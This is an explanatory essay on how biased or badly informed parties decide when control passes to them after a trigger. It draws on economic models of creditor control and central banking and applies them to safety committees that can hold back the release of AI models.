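# Bias and competence of the party that takes control after a trigger

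## What it means for the party taking control to be biased or badly informed

Contracts, laws and company rules sometimes transfer the power to decide from one party to another when a stated condition is met. Economists have studied such transfers since at least the early 1990s, mostly in lending, and AI companies and governments have recently begun to use them for the release of AI models. A common worry is that the party taking control will decide badly, because its interests make it too cautious or too lax, or because it does not know enough.

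At the end of September 2005, Digital Generation Systems, a listed American company, was in breach of a loan covenant on its leverage, a measure of how heavily it had borrowed. A covenant is a condition in a loan contract whose breach gives the lender power over the borrower, and this breach allowed the lenders to demand the whole loan back at once. They waived it in November, but cut the company's credit line from $15.0 million to $4.5 million, added a percentage point to the interest rate spread and halved the capital spending they would allow. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, report that the company had very strong cash flows the following year. This case alone doesn't show whether the lenders had reined in a firm that was overspending or restricted a business that was sound all along.

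OpenAI answers to a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lets the SSC require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even when the risk thresholds in force would permit the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally requested a delay twice, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). Such a delay may protect the public from a dangerous model or keep a harmless and useful one off the market.

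### Triggers and the parties to them

A trigger is a condition, set by agreement or law, that transfers decision power to another party when it is met. The original decision-maker is the party that held the power before, here the management of Digital Generation Systems or the executives and directors of OpenAI's business. The receiving party is the party that gains the power, here the lenders or the SSC. Deployment authority is the power to allow, restrict, halt or withdraw the release of an AI model.

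Either party can let something harmful go ahead (a wrong release) or stop something harmless (a wrong hold). A lender makes the first mistake when it leaves a failing firm free to waste what it has left, and the second when it cuts back or closes a firm that would have recovered. Original decision-makers sometimes hold things back too. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had itself chosen not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

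In lending, the trigger is usually a somewhat arbitrary number. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) gives the example of a borrower that must keep its net worth above $1 billion. The firm should differ little between $1.05 billion and $0.95 billion, but the lender has control rights only at the lower figure. In the standard model, which Aghion and Bolton published in 1992 and *Financial Contracting* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) summarises, the contract ties control to a signal that both sides can write into it, and that signal reflects the true state of the firm only with noise. A breach is therefore weak evidence of failure. Nini and colleagues found that between 10% and 20% of listed non-financial American firms were in breach of a covenant in any given year from 1996 to 2008, and that more than half of the firms newly in breach still had positive operating cash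 flow. A lender that gains control still has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with the firm.

The SSC's power doesn't depend on a number like this. The memorandum provides for a right to approve the business's actions "relating to safety and security", a phrase that leaves a good deal to interpretation. AI companies do have numerical or semi-numerical triggers, however. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines an if-then commitment as a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that release or development will be delayed if they are not ready. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers will have no easy way to get that help from it.

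Such a promise contains a trigger but does not always give another party control. A company that adopts one voluntarily may still decide for itself whether the condition has been met and how to act on it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and complained that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The company can also rewrite the trigger. Anthropic, for example, has replaced its pledge to pause development at a fixed threshold with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

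### When holding is the right decision

Judging a receiving party too cautious requires a standard for how cautious it should be. Suppose it must either release an AI model or hold it. Let p be the probability that the model would do serious harm, D the loss from releasing a harmful model, and H the loss from holding a harmless one. D and H include everyone's losses, whoever makes the decision.

| | The model is harmful (probability p) | The model is harmless (probability 1 − p) |
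|---|---|---|
| Release | Wrong release: loss D | No loss |
| Hold | No loss | Wrong hold: loss H |

Releasing the model costs pD on average, and holding it costs (1 − p)H. Holding is right when

pD > (1 − p)H.

Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + D) > H, so the condition becomes

p > H / (H + D).

The right-hand side is the cut-off. If D is 99 and H is 1, it equals 1/100, or 1%. At a risk of 2%, the expected loss is 1.98 from releasing the model and 0.98 from holding it, so the model should be held. At a risk of 0.5%, the expected losses are 0.495 and 0.995, so it should be released. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of D to H. It is 10% when D is nine times H and 50% when the two are equal.

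A party that applies this rule perfectly will still make mistakes. If each of 1,000 models has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the rule is to release them all. On average, five will do harm, for a total loss of 495, compared with about 995 for holding them all. None of these five wrong releases shows that the party decided badly, nor does a single wrong hold. Judging a receiving party fairly requires either a run of cases or knowledge of what it believed at the time.

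H depends heavily on the kind of hold. It is small for a two-week delay but may be large for the withdrawal of a model that businesses already rely on, so the same party may rightly apply different cut-offs to the two. Extra safeguards can also reduce p at a lower cost than a full hold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers that took this approach in 2025. They could not rule out that new models had crossed a capability threshold, so they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. Nobody had to show that harm was likely, because a small probability was enough when D far exceeded the cost of the precaution.

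AI companies seldom put figures on any of this. Bengio and colleagues note that the companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues hold that a company should state the most risk it will accept as a probability and a severity of harm, which would disclose most of what determines the cut-off. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion. Without a stated cut-off, an outsider who disagrees with a decision cannot easily tell whether the disagreement is about p or about how the company weighs D against H.

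### Bias and competence

Bias here means a systematic difference between the level of risk at which a party stops something and the level that would be best for everyone affected. In the example above, any cut-off other than 1% is biased. Bias usually comes from the party's own share of the losses and need not involve prejudice or bad faith. Suppose a safety body takes the full blame for any harm but bears only a tenth of the loss from a needless hold. Its private H is 0.1, so it will hold any model whose risk exceeds 0.1/99.1, or about 0.1%. A developer that bears the whole loss from delay but only a tenth of the harm will release any model whose risk is below about 9%. Moving the decision from the developer to the safety body replaces one bias with another, and which bias does more damage depends on the sizes of D and H.

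Competence is how well a party can tell harmful cases from harmless ones and run whatever it has taken over. Telling the cases apart depends on how accurately the party estimates p. For AI models, that estimate can be too high or too low. According to the Carnegie Endowment's primer, a model that appears to lack a dangerous capability in testing may show it under different prompts, after further training or with more tools, while a model that appears to have the capability may only have memorised similar tasks.

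A party can be unbiased but badly informed. For example, a committee might have a cut-off of exactly 1% but be unable to make sense of the test results. It reviews a hundred models, and its members know that about two in a hundred are harmful, but not which ones. As far as they can tell, each model carries a 2% risk, so they hold all hundred, 98 of them wrongly, for a total loss of 98. This is the right decision given what they know, since releasing every model would mean a loss of 198. A committee that could read the tests perfectly would hold only the two harmful models and lose nothing.

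A party can also be biased and well informed. Suppose a bank has followed a borrower for years and correctly estimates that the firm has a 20% chance of failing. Keeping the firm open would waste $6 million if it is doomed, and closing it would destroy $4 million of future value if it is sound. For everyone together, closing is better only if the chance of failure is above 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, so the firm should stay open. But the bank would bear all of the $6 million loss and only $1 million of the $4 million loss, because the owners would have kept the rest of the future value. For the bank, closing is better once the chance of failure is above 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%, so it closes the firm.

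Better information would change the committee's decisions but not the bank's. The bank would decide differently only if its share of the losses changed, perhaps because the owners paid it to keep the firm open. Bias and incompetence therefore need different remedies, but they are easy to confuse. An outsider who saw the committee hold 98 harmless models would probably call it timid, although its cut-off was perfect. When D is much larger than H, almost all the errors that ignorance causes are on the side of caution, so a one-sided record is poor evidence of bias. Whether the party starts releasing things once it has better tests is stronger evidence.

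One case is hard to classify as bias or incompetence. A reviewer who always doubles the true risk and holds when that estimate reaches 1% behaves just like one who estimates the risk correctly and holds at 0.5%. It makes sense to count the doubling as a failure of competence, because a record of past forecasts and outcomes could be used to correct it.

Receiving parties of the same type can differ in competence. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, an analysis of US Census Bureau data, found that firms in breach of a covenant cut jobs and investment mainly in their noncore business lines and less productive establishments. The cuts were concentrated in cases where the key lenders had experience in the industry. This fits the idea that informed lenders know where to cut, but it doesn't show whether they cut too much.

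### The power to stop and the power to run

How much competence a receiving party needs depends on the powers it receives. A party that can only stop something needs little more than a decent estimate of p. A party that has to run the thing must also hire people, set priorities, keep customers and pay bills. A state that takes over a school district, for example, has to keep the schools open. The party may do all of this badly even if it was right to step in.

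Lenders mostly hold the narrower power. A breach lets them demand repayment and cancel undrawn credit, but it does not let them manage the firm, and American lender-liability law protects shareholders against creditors that interfere directly in management. When the lenders of Digital Generation Systems halved its ceiling on capital spending, they did not have to know which projects deserved the remaining money. Some lenders get closer to running a firm by attaching conditions and advice to a waiver. Nini and colleagues cite the doughnut company Krispy Kreme, whose concessions after a breach included replacing its chief executive with a turnaround specialist. The lenders did not need to know how to turn the company around because the specialist did.

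Most arrangements for AI also transfer only the power to stop. The SSC can require safeguards and halt a release, but the memorandum does not give it the job of training models or managing the company. The nonprofit's board comes closer to having the power to run the company, since it alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, but it would still only be choosing the people who manage the company. If-then commitments are narrower still, since they are promises about safeguards and when to pause.

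This keeps the demands on a safety body fairly modest, but they are higher than if it only had the power to halt. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that his committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Judging whether the mitigations have been met takes technical knowledge. For example, the committee may have to judge whether a safeguard that survived a week of attempts to break it would also survive determined attackers after release. A committee without that knowledge can hold the model back indefinitely or take the developer's word that the problem is fixed.

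## Why a lender in control may close a firm too readily

A creditor that takes control of a firm may close it or sell its assets even though the firm would be worth more if it continued. Economists call this liquidation bias, and their main explanations for it apply even if the creditor is well informed. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) laid much of the groundwork with a model of a deal between a founder with no money and a wealthy investor.

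### The founder, the investor and the later decision

The founder has a project that costs K, and the investor must supply all the money. Investors compete for the project, so the founder can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which an investor accepts if it expects to get at least K back. The investor values only money. The founder also values private benefits, which are non-monetary gains from running the firm that she cannot transfer to anyone else. Vauhkonen (2004), in *Essays on financial contracting*, mentions personal satisfaction, reputation and the wish to keep a family business going when it earns little. Hart (2001), in the survey *Financial Contracting*, adds less benign ones, such as the power to give jobs to incompetent relatives.

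The deal runs as follows:

1. The two sides sign a contract and the investor pays K. The contract divides the cash that the project will earn and settles who will make a later decision.
2. The state of the world becomes clear. The project may turn out to be sound or poor, for instance, in ways that nobody could have described in the contract. Both sides see the state, but a court cannot verify it. A court can verify only a signal, such as early profits, which usually matches the state but not always.
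3. The founder and the investor may renegotiate.
4. The party in control chooses an action, such as closing the firm or continuing.
5. The project pays out its cash, and the founder enjoys her private benefits.

The contract is incomplete because no court could enforce a clause requiring the parties to continue the project if it is sound and close it otherwise. The contract can only specify who decides, which may be the founder, the investor, or one or the other depending on the signal. Ordinary debt works roughly like the last arrangement, since the founder stays in control until bad results give control to the lender.

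In Hart's notation, V is the project's cash, B is the founder's private benefits and θ is the founder's share of the cash. The founder wants to maximize B + θV and the investor wants to maximize V, but the best decision for the two together maximizes B + V. If the founder kept all the cash (θ = 1), she would always make the best decision, but the investor would get nothing back and would never fund the project.

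### An example in numbers

Suppose the contract gives all the cash to the investor. In the good state, closing the firm yields 60 in cash, while continuing yields 50 in cash plus 25 in private benefits. Continuing is worth 75 in total, so the firm should continue. An investor in control compares 60 with 50 and closes the firm, which destroys 15 of value.

Continuing would cost the investor 10 and be worth 25 to the founder, so both would be better off if she paid the investor between 10 and 25 to continue. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely reach the efficient outcome no matter who starts with the right to decide. But the founder has no money, which is why she needed an investor, and she has already signed away the cash from the project. She has only her private benefits left, and she cannot transfer them, so the investor closes the firm.

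In a bad state, closing still yields 60, but continuing yields only 30 in cash plus 25 in private benefits. Continuing is worth 55 in total, so closing is efficient, and an investor in control would close the firm. A founder in control gets 25 from continuing and nothing from closing, so she refuses to close unless the investor pays her. The investor gains 30 from a closure and the founder loses 25, so they can agree on a payment between 25 and 30. The firm then closes, but the investor keeps only 30 to 35 of the 60. An investor that expects this may refuse to fund the project.

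When a founder and an investor renegotiate, the investor can pay a reluctant founder to accept closure, but a founder with no money can't pay an investor who is eager to close to keep the firm open. An investor may also threaten to close a firm even in the good state, to extract a larger share of its future value (Yerramilli 2011). An outsider who hears such a threat can't easily tell whether the investor prefers to close the firm or is only bargaining.

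To compare the ways of allocating control, suppose the two states are equally likely and the signal is always right. Suppose also that the founder has all the bargaining power, so the investor keeps just 30 when it pays the founder to close the firm.

| Party in control | Investor's average cash | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Founder in both states | (50 + 30)/2 = 40 | (75 + 60)/2 = 67.5 |
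| Investor in both states | (60 + 60)/2 = 60 | (60 + 60)/2 = 60 |
| Founder in the good state, investor in the bad state | (50 + 60)/2 = 55 | (75 + 60)/2 = 67.5 |

If the project costs 40 or less, the founder can keep control in both states and no value is lost. If it costs 52, nobody will fund it on those terms. An investor would fund it in return for control in both states, but would then close the firm even in the good state, which would lose 7.5 on average. If control depends on the signal instead, the project is funded and the right decision is made in both states. If the project costs 58, the investor will fund it only in return for full control, and the founder has to accept that a sound firm will close. Vauhkonen describes this as a pecking order, in which the founder gives up more control the more money she needs.

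A founder can also protect herself by holding cash. An investor with full control expects 60 back, so it would be willing to pay 60 at the start. If the project costs 50, the founder could save the extra 10 and use it in the good state to pay the investor to continue. If the project costs 52, she could save only 8, which is not enough. In a retrospective essay, *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Bolton (2014) counts such cash reserves among the model's predictions.

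### When each allocation is best

Itay Goldstein's lecture notes at the Wharton School set out when each party should have control. The founder should have it if the efficient action is always the one with the larger private benefits, as long as the investor can still recover its money. If the efficient action is always the one that yields more cash, control should go to the investor. Control that depends on a signal is useful when neither condition holds. In Goldstein's example, the founder always wants to expand and the investor never does, but expansion is efficient only in the good state. Signal-based control works well here only if the signal tracks the state closely. Hart adds a simpler case in which the project is certain to return at least K whatever anyone decides, so the investor needs no control because safe debt will repay it.

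The model does not require the investor to take over when the firm does badly. Hart notes that a successful start-up may outgrow its founder, in which case the investor should take over when the firm does well. But he cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 firms, in which the venture capitalists got full control if the firm performed poorly and gave up most of their control rights if it performed very well. Hart tentatively suggests that this is because a founder has little reason to work for the firm's success if she will lose her job as a result.

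### An extra condition

Aghion and Bolton claimed that, for some project costs, control that depends on the signal is strictly better than full investor control. In *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a published comment on their article, Vauhkonen (2002) showed that this holds only under an additional condition. Aghion and Bolton's comparison used an investor-control contract that gave the founder the same share of the cash whatever the signal, while Vauhkonen let that share depend on the signal.

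In the example, suppose the investor has control throughout, but the founder gets a sixth of the cash after a good signal and nothing after a bad one. In the good state, the investor would get 50 from closing (five-sixths of 60) and about 42 from continuing. The founder can now offer to give up her sixth if the firm continues. That raises the investor's cash from continuing to 50, as much as it would get from closing, so the firm continues. The investor averages 55 and the total value averages 67.5, the same as when control depends on the signal.

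The two contracts give the investor different amounts only when the signal is good but the state is bad. If control depends on the signal, the founder is then in charge, and the investor has to pay her to close the firm, which leaves it with 30. Under Vauhkonen's contract the investor closes the firm itself and keeps five-sixths of 60, or 50. For control that depends on the signal to be strictly better, the following has to hold:

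cash from continuing in the bad state > cash from closing in the bad state × (cash from continuing in the good state / cash from closing in the good state).

Here the left-hand side is 30 and the right-hand side is 60 × 50/60 = 50, so the condition fails. Vauhkonen calculates that it also fails in Aghion and Bolton's numerical example. His comment does not refute the bias, since an investor that holds all the cash still closes a sound firm. But it weakens the case for moving control between the parties, because dividing the cash carefully can sometimes achieve the same result.

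### Capped claims and assets that need their founder

Aghion and Bolton's investor closes too readily because it ignores the founder's private benefits. A lender can have the same bias even when there are no private benefits, because it can't receive more than it is owed. Suppose a firm owes its lender 60. Closing yields 60, and continuing yields either 120 or 20 with equal probability, an average of 70. The lender closes the firm because it gets 60 that way, whereas continuing would give it either 60 or 20, an average of 40, with the shareholders keeping everything above 60. Hart observes that creditors in this position will even sell productive assets or cut off money for good investments, since the future profits would go to someone else.

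Renegotiation is more likely to succeed here, because shareholders often have money. In this example they gain 30 on average if the firm continues and the lender loses 20, so they could pay the lender to wait. Hart works through a similar case, in which a creditor would gain 10 by stepping in and the shareholder would lose 16.24. But managers who expect the shareholder to buy off the creditor have less reason to pay their debts. Hart, like Dewatripont and Tirole before him, therefore sees some use in a tough creditor.

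Hart and Moore (1998), in *Default and Renegotiation*, attributed inefficient closures to the lender's inability to replace the founder or trust her to pay later. They assumed that only the founder can make the assets earn anything, and that she can divert the earnings but not the assets. In one of their examples, the assets cost 20 and the founder has 7, so she borrows 13 and could promise to repay 14 after one period. By then the firm has earned either 21 or 9, with equal probability. The assets will earn 18 if she keeps them for a second period, but would fetch only 6 if sold instead. After the second period they are worthless, so the lender would have nothing to seize and she would pay it nothing.

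The founder repays the 14 and carries on if the firm earns 21, but defaults if it earns 9. The lender has all the bargaining power in this example, so it takes the 9 and sells half of the assets for 3. The founder keeps the other half, which will earn her 9, as much as she would have had by walking away with the cash. The half the lender sold would also have earned 9, so the sale destroys 6 of value. The founder would promise the lender a share of those later earnings, but the lender knows she would break the promise once the assets were worthless.

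Extra cash also helps here. Hart and Moore show that the founder does better to borrow 16, keep the additional 3 in reserve and, in effect, rent the assets for the first period. If earnings are poor, the lender then sells a third of the assets instead of half.

### How much of this is lack of know-how

In Aghion and Bolton's model, the investor is biased but fully competent. Their abstract describes two parties with conflicting objectives. Both parties in the model see the state of the world, and an action has the same result whoever chooses it. Their argument for why the investor closes firms therefore doesn't rely on it being bad at running them.

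The first version of the model came a little closer to being about competence. Bolton recalls that he and Aghion first assumed that the founder and the financier held different beliefs, with the founder generally more optimistic about risky investments. That assumption did not imply that the investor was the one who was wrong. Colleagues almost unanimously advised them to drop it. Bolton writes that contract theorists were not ready for incomplete contracts and differences of opinion in the same paper, so he and Aghion switched to private benefits.

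In later models, the lender can judge a firm but cannot run one. In Hart and Moore's model, the assets earn nothing without the founder, although the lender knows as much about them as she does. *Contractual Resolutions of Financial Distress* (Gennaioli and Rossi, 2012) describes an investor with money but "no human capital to run the firm". This lack of skill explains why a lender cannot simply take over the business and continue it, but not why the lender refuses to leave the founder in place. In Hart and Moore's model, the lender refuses because the founder is short of cash and cannot make a promise that the lender can believe.

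### Giving the creditor a stake

Gennaioli and Rossi argue that creditor control need not lead to too many closures. They propose giving the controlling creditor a stake in the reorganised firm and, where necessary, reducing its claim on the proceeds of closing. In the earlier example, the controlling creditor would get all of the cash if the firm continued but only 50 of the 60 if it closed, with the remaining 10 going to creditors without control.

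In the good state the controlling creditor gets 50 either way, so it has no reason to close the firm. In the bad state it gets 50 from closing and 30 from continuing, so it closes. It makes the right decision both times, and no court has to verify a signal, because the creditor acts on what it knows. The creditors together receive 50 in the good state and 60 in the bad one, an average of 55, enough to fund a project that costs 52.

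This arrangement can fail because the creditors as a group would gain 10 from closing a sound firm, so the controlling creditor might still buy up the other claims and close it. Gennaioli and Rossi propose spreading those claims among many small creditors. Each would hold out for the full amount it would receive if the firm closed, so the buyer would gain nothing.

The solution also needs strong investor protection, which Gennaioli and Rossi measure by the share of a firm's earnings that the law can force the founder to hand over. If the controlling creditor could collect 60 or more from continuing in the good state, its claim on a closure would not have to be reduced. But suppose the founder can divert so much that continuing brings creditors only 20 in the good state and even less in the bad one. The controlling creditor's claim on a closure must then fall to 20. The creditors together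 would receive 20 in the good state and 60 in the bad one, an average of 40, so they would not fund the project, which costs 52.

To raise the average to 52, the founder would have to let the creditors close the sound firm three times in five. Gennaioli and Rossi (2008), in *Optimal Resolutions of Financial Distress by Contract*, an earlier version built around debt that converts into shares, accept this kind of closure because under weak protection the firm could not get funded without it. The creditor's readiness to close is still costly after the fact.

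### What carries over to a safety body

A safety body with power over the release of an AI model is somewhat like a creditor with a capped claim, since it gets no share of the gains from a successful release. Hart and Moore's problem applies less well, because a body that halts a release doesn't seize the model and sell it for parts, and the developer can still release the model later.

Paying the party that takes control to change its mind sometimes works in lending, but a safety body cannot properly take money to drop an objection. This holds even though a large developer, unlike the penniless founder, could afford to pay. Such a payment could also harm people outside the bargain. In the lending examples, the parties to the bargain bear all the gains and losses, so a deal that suits all of them is efficient. The people whom a dangerous model would harm have no part in a bargain between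 a developer and a safety body, so a payment that pleased both could leave those people worse off. Gennaioli and Rossi leave out the effects of a closure on third parties such as workers. Giving the safety body a stake in the developer's profits has a similar defect. The stake would make the body care about needless holds, but could also make it as lax as the developer.

The safety body can, however, accept added safeguards. In the earlier example, a harmful release causes a loss of 99 and a needless hold a loss of 1, and the body stops any model whose risk is above about 0.1%. It therefore stops a model with a risk of 0.4%, even though the expected loss is about 0.40 from releasing that model and about 1.00 from holding it. If the developer spends 0.2 on safeguards that cut the risk to 0.08%, the body allows the release. The total expected loss, including the safeguards, is then about 0.28,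 which is lower than the loss from holding the model or releasing it unchanged.

If the same safeguards had cost 0.5, the total would have been about 0.58. The body's excess caution would have left everyone worse off than an immediate release, though still much better off than a hold. The SSC can make this kind of bargain because it can require safeguards. If no available safeguard brings the risk below the body's cut-off, the model stays on hold and the full loss from the bias remains.

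## When a bias toward caution is wanted

Closing a sound firm or holding back a harmless model wastes value. An over-cautious party may still be the right choice to take control, because people who expect it to take over may behave better beforehand, or because the only alternative has a worse bias. There are four such arguments, and they fail under different conditions.

### Deterring managers with a harsh creditor

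*A Theory of Debt and Equity* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1994) argues that a firm benefits from having two kinds of investor, because its results can then determine which kind is in control. Shareholders have control while results are good, and they mostly leave the managers alone. Creditors take over after poor results and tend to interfere, by cutting the firm back, selling parts of it or closing it. Managers dislike interference, so they work to keep the results good.

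Creditors prefer safe, interfering choices because they never receive more than they are owed. Suppose a firm owes its creditor 50. Selling a division would make the firm worth 55 for certain, while the manager's plan would make it worth either 90 or 30 with equal probability, an average of 60. The creditor sells the division because the sale ensures it is repaid the full 50, while the plan would repay it only 40 on average.

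Putting the creditor in charge can still be better overall, even though its choice wastes 5. Suppose the manager values being left alone at 10. Working hard takes 3 away from her and raises the chance of good results from 50% to 90%, and good results add 20 to the value of the firm. An outsider who cared about everyone would leave her alone after poor results, because her plan was worth more. She would get her 10 either way, so she would not work hard. If the creditor takes over instead, she loses 10 after poor results. Working hard makes that loss 40 percentage points less likely, which is worth 4 to her, so she does it. The average total value, counting her 10 and the effort she puts in, is 80 with the outsider and 83.5 with the creditor, even though the creditor makes the wasteful choice one time in ten.

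The threat can work without anyone carrying it out. In Hart's example, a firm costs 56 to set up and soon earns 50. Its manager cares most about the firm's survival, so she hoards more cash against a future emergency than is good for the investors. Stepping in to take the cash would cost an investor 18. A sole shareholder would let her keep 40 of the 50, because money left in the firm still belongs to the shareholder and may come back later. The firm would then be worth only 52.25 to investors, so nobody would fund it.

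Hart then adds a short-term creditor to whom the firm owes 20. The creditor gains nothing from money left in the firm, and it can recover the cost of stepping in, so it would step in over any shortfall. The manager therefore pays the 20 in full. The firm is now worth exactly 56 and can find funding, and the creditor never has to act. *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Interests* (Berglof and von Thadden, 1994) similarly finds that an investor with only short-term claims bargains harder than one that would also share in the firm's later revenue.

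Deterrence fails if the creditor relents or never learns of the poor results. In the example with the manager, hard work is worth 4 to her only if poor results always lead to interference. If they lead to it less than three-quarters of the time, hard work is worth less than the 3 she gives up to do it, and she stops. Creditors do sometimes relent, and shareholders may pay them to. Hart points out that shareholders will not do this if they have to settle with the creditor before the manager decides how much to pay, because the threat is still useful to them.

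A harsher punishment makes up for some leniency, but it also gives managers more reason to hide bad news. If the manager lost 20 instead of 10 from interference, interference would need to follow only three-eighths of poor results to keep her working. She would also gain twice as much from hiding those results.

Harshness also does direct harm when poor results come from bad luck. *Optimal debt with unobservable investments* (Povel and Raith, 2004) studies a founder whose investor can see neither her effort nor her revenue. In the basic debt contract, the chance that the investor closes the project is just high enough to stop the founder from lying about her revenue. If finishing the project is worth 20 to her and she pays 4 too little, that chance is 4/20, or 20%. A harsher contract can induce her to work harder or take less risk, but it also closes more unlucky projects. Povel and Raith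 find that either contract may be better, depending on the numbers.

A harsh safety body could deter AI developers in the same way. A developer that expects a long hold after a failed test has a reason to do more safety work before the test. But it also has a reason to test less or to describe the results favourably.

### Offsetting a known temptation

A biased party can also be useful because its bias counters a temptation that anyone in its position would face. Rogoff (1985) made this argument about central bankers in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. A central bank can briefly raise employment by creating more inflation than people expected when they agreed on their wages. People know this, so they expect inflation and ask for higher wages, and the country ends up with high inflation and no extra employment. Promising low inflation does not help, because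 people know the bank will want to break the promise once wages are fixed. Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

The trade-off is easy to see in a simplified version of the model. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expect, and u an unpredictable shock to the economy, such as a jump in the oil price. The shock has an average of zero and a variance of σ². Employment, measured from its normal level, is

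y = π − πᵉ − u.

Society wants zero inflation and employment of k, which is somewhat above normal. Its loss is (y − k)² + π², where y is employment and π is inflation. The banker instead minimises (y − k)² + wπ², where w is the weight on inflation. A banker with w = 1 shares society's preferences, and one with a higher w is more averse to inflation than society is.

1. People form their expectation πᵉ and fix wages.
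2. The shock u hits, and the banker sees it.
3. The banker chooses the inflation rate that minimises the banker's own loss, which is π = (πᵉ + k + u)/(1 + w).

People foresee step 3 and know that u is zero on average, so they expect πᵉ = k/w. Putting this back into the equations gives society's average loss:

k² + k²/w² + σ²(1 + w²)/(1 + w)².

No banker can change the first term. The second is the loss from the inflation that temptation causes, and it shrinks as w rises. The third is the loss from the shocks. It is lowest at w = 1 and grows as w increases above 1, because a banker who is very averse to inflation does little to protect employment when a shock hits.

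If k and σ are both 1, society's loss is 2.50 with a banker who shares its preferences and 2.00 with one who cares only about inflation. The loss is lowest, at 1.73, when the banker's weight on inflation is about 3.2. If the shocks are twice as large (σ = 2), the best weight is only about 1.9, and a banker who cares only about inflation is worse than one who shares society's preferences, with a loss of 5 compared with 4.

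A little extra aversion to inflation always helps in this model. The loss from shocks is at its minimum at w = 1, so a small increase in w hardly changes it but immediately reduces the loss from expected inflation. Rogoff used similar reasoning to show that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

The argument depends on knowing in which direction bankers are tempted to err. If they were already too afraid of inflation, appointing a more fearful one would do harm. The argument also requires that nobody overrule the banker later, since people who expected the banker to be overruled would expect inflation again. A rule may restrain inflation without requiring a banker with unusual preferences. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does.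 Its solution is a legal cap on inflation, below which the bank may do as it likes.

A safety body could face a similar temptation. Suppose a developer arrives with a finished model, an announced launch date and no safeguards. By then the body may be reluctant to impose a three-month wait for safeguards, although the developer would have built them in time if it had expected a hold. A body with a reputation for extra caution would be more likely to insist on the wait. But if its members already fear blame for a harmful release more than the harm of a needless hold, they will be tempted to hold models too readily, and more cautious members would make that problem worse.

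### Comparing opposite biases

When no unbiased party is available, it matters which bias does less damage. In the running example, with D = 99 and H = 1, the right cut-off is a risk of 1%. A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm would use a cut-off of about 9.2%, and a safety body that counts the harm tenfold would use about 0.1%.

The developer mistakenly releases when the risk is between 1% and 9.2%, and the body mistakenly holds when it is between 0.1% and 1%. The avoidable loss is the expected loss from the choice made minus the expected loss from the better choice. At a risk of p, it is 99p − (1 − p), or 100p − 1, for a mistaken release, and 1 − 100p for a mistaken hold. Each party's avoidable loss is largest at its own cut-off, where it is about 8.2 per decision for the developer and about 0.9 for the body.

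The same calculation works for any D and H. If the developer divides the harm by m and the body multiplies it by m, the worst avoidable losses are

developer: HD(m − 1)/(mH + D)

safety body: HD(m − 1)/(H + mD).

The two expressions differ only in the denominator, so the developer's worst case is worse than the body's when D is larger than H, and less bad when D is smaller.

The worst case is a poor guide to the average loss, which depends on how often the risk falls in each range. The cautious body causes a loss of 0.7 each time it holds a model with a 0.3% risk, and the developer causes a loss of 4 each time it releases one with a 5% risk. If there are at least six of the safer models for every riskier one, the cautious body causes the greater total loss. If the two kinds are equally common, the developer causes nearly six times as much loss as the body. People who agree about D and H can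 therefore disagree about whom to put in charge because they disagree about how many models are dangerous.

H = 1 might be right for a short delay. If each month of delay does 1 unit of harm, a hold that nobody lifts for a little over four years does 50. Permanently losing a very useful model, or every model of a certain type, could be worse than the harm the body fears. In the table, D stays at 99 and the factor m stays at 10.

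| Loss from a needless hold (H) | Right cut-off | Developer's cut-off | Safety body's cut-off | Developer's worst avoidable loss | Safety body's worst avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 34% | 83% | 4.8% | 74 | 43 |
| 200 | 67% | 95% | 17% | 85 | 150 |

At H = 50 the cautious body still has the smaller worst case, but the gap is much narrower. At H = 200 its worst case is nearly twice as bad as the developer's. The case for a cautious body is therefore strongest for short holds that somebody must review, and weak for open-ended ones.

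Holds also achieve less if rivals release similar models anyway. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will soon release a model that would do the same harm. A hold then prevents only a tenth of the harm on average, or 9.9. The right cut-off becomes 1/(1 + 9.9), or 9.2%, the same as that of the developer that seemed too lax. If the safety body ignores the rival, it wrongly holds models at every risk between 0.1% and 9.2%.

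This result assumes that a second harmful model adds nothing to the harm done by the first, which may not be true of, for example, models that criminals use. Developers also have an incentive to claim that their rivals will go ahead. If the safety body also has power over the rivals, the original numbers apply.

### Getting an investigator to work harder

The comparison so far takes p as given, but somebody has to work to estimate it. An official on a fixed salary may not try very hard, but may try harder if they care strongly about the outcome.

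Bubb and Warren (2014), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, use this idea to explain why an American president would appoint officials who oppose each other. In January 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a much tighter limit on ozone. In September 2011 a White House office that reviews regulations blocked it. President Obama had appointed the heads of both. Bubb and Warren argue that a president gains from choosing a zealous agency head and a more moderate reviewer.

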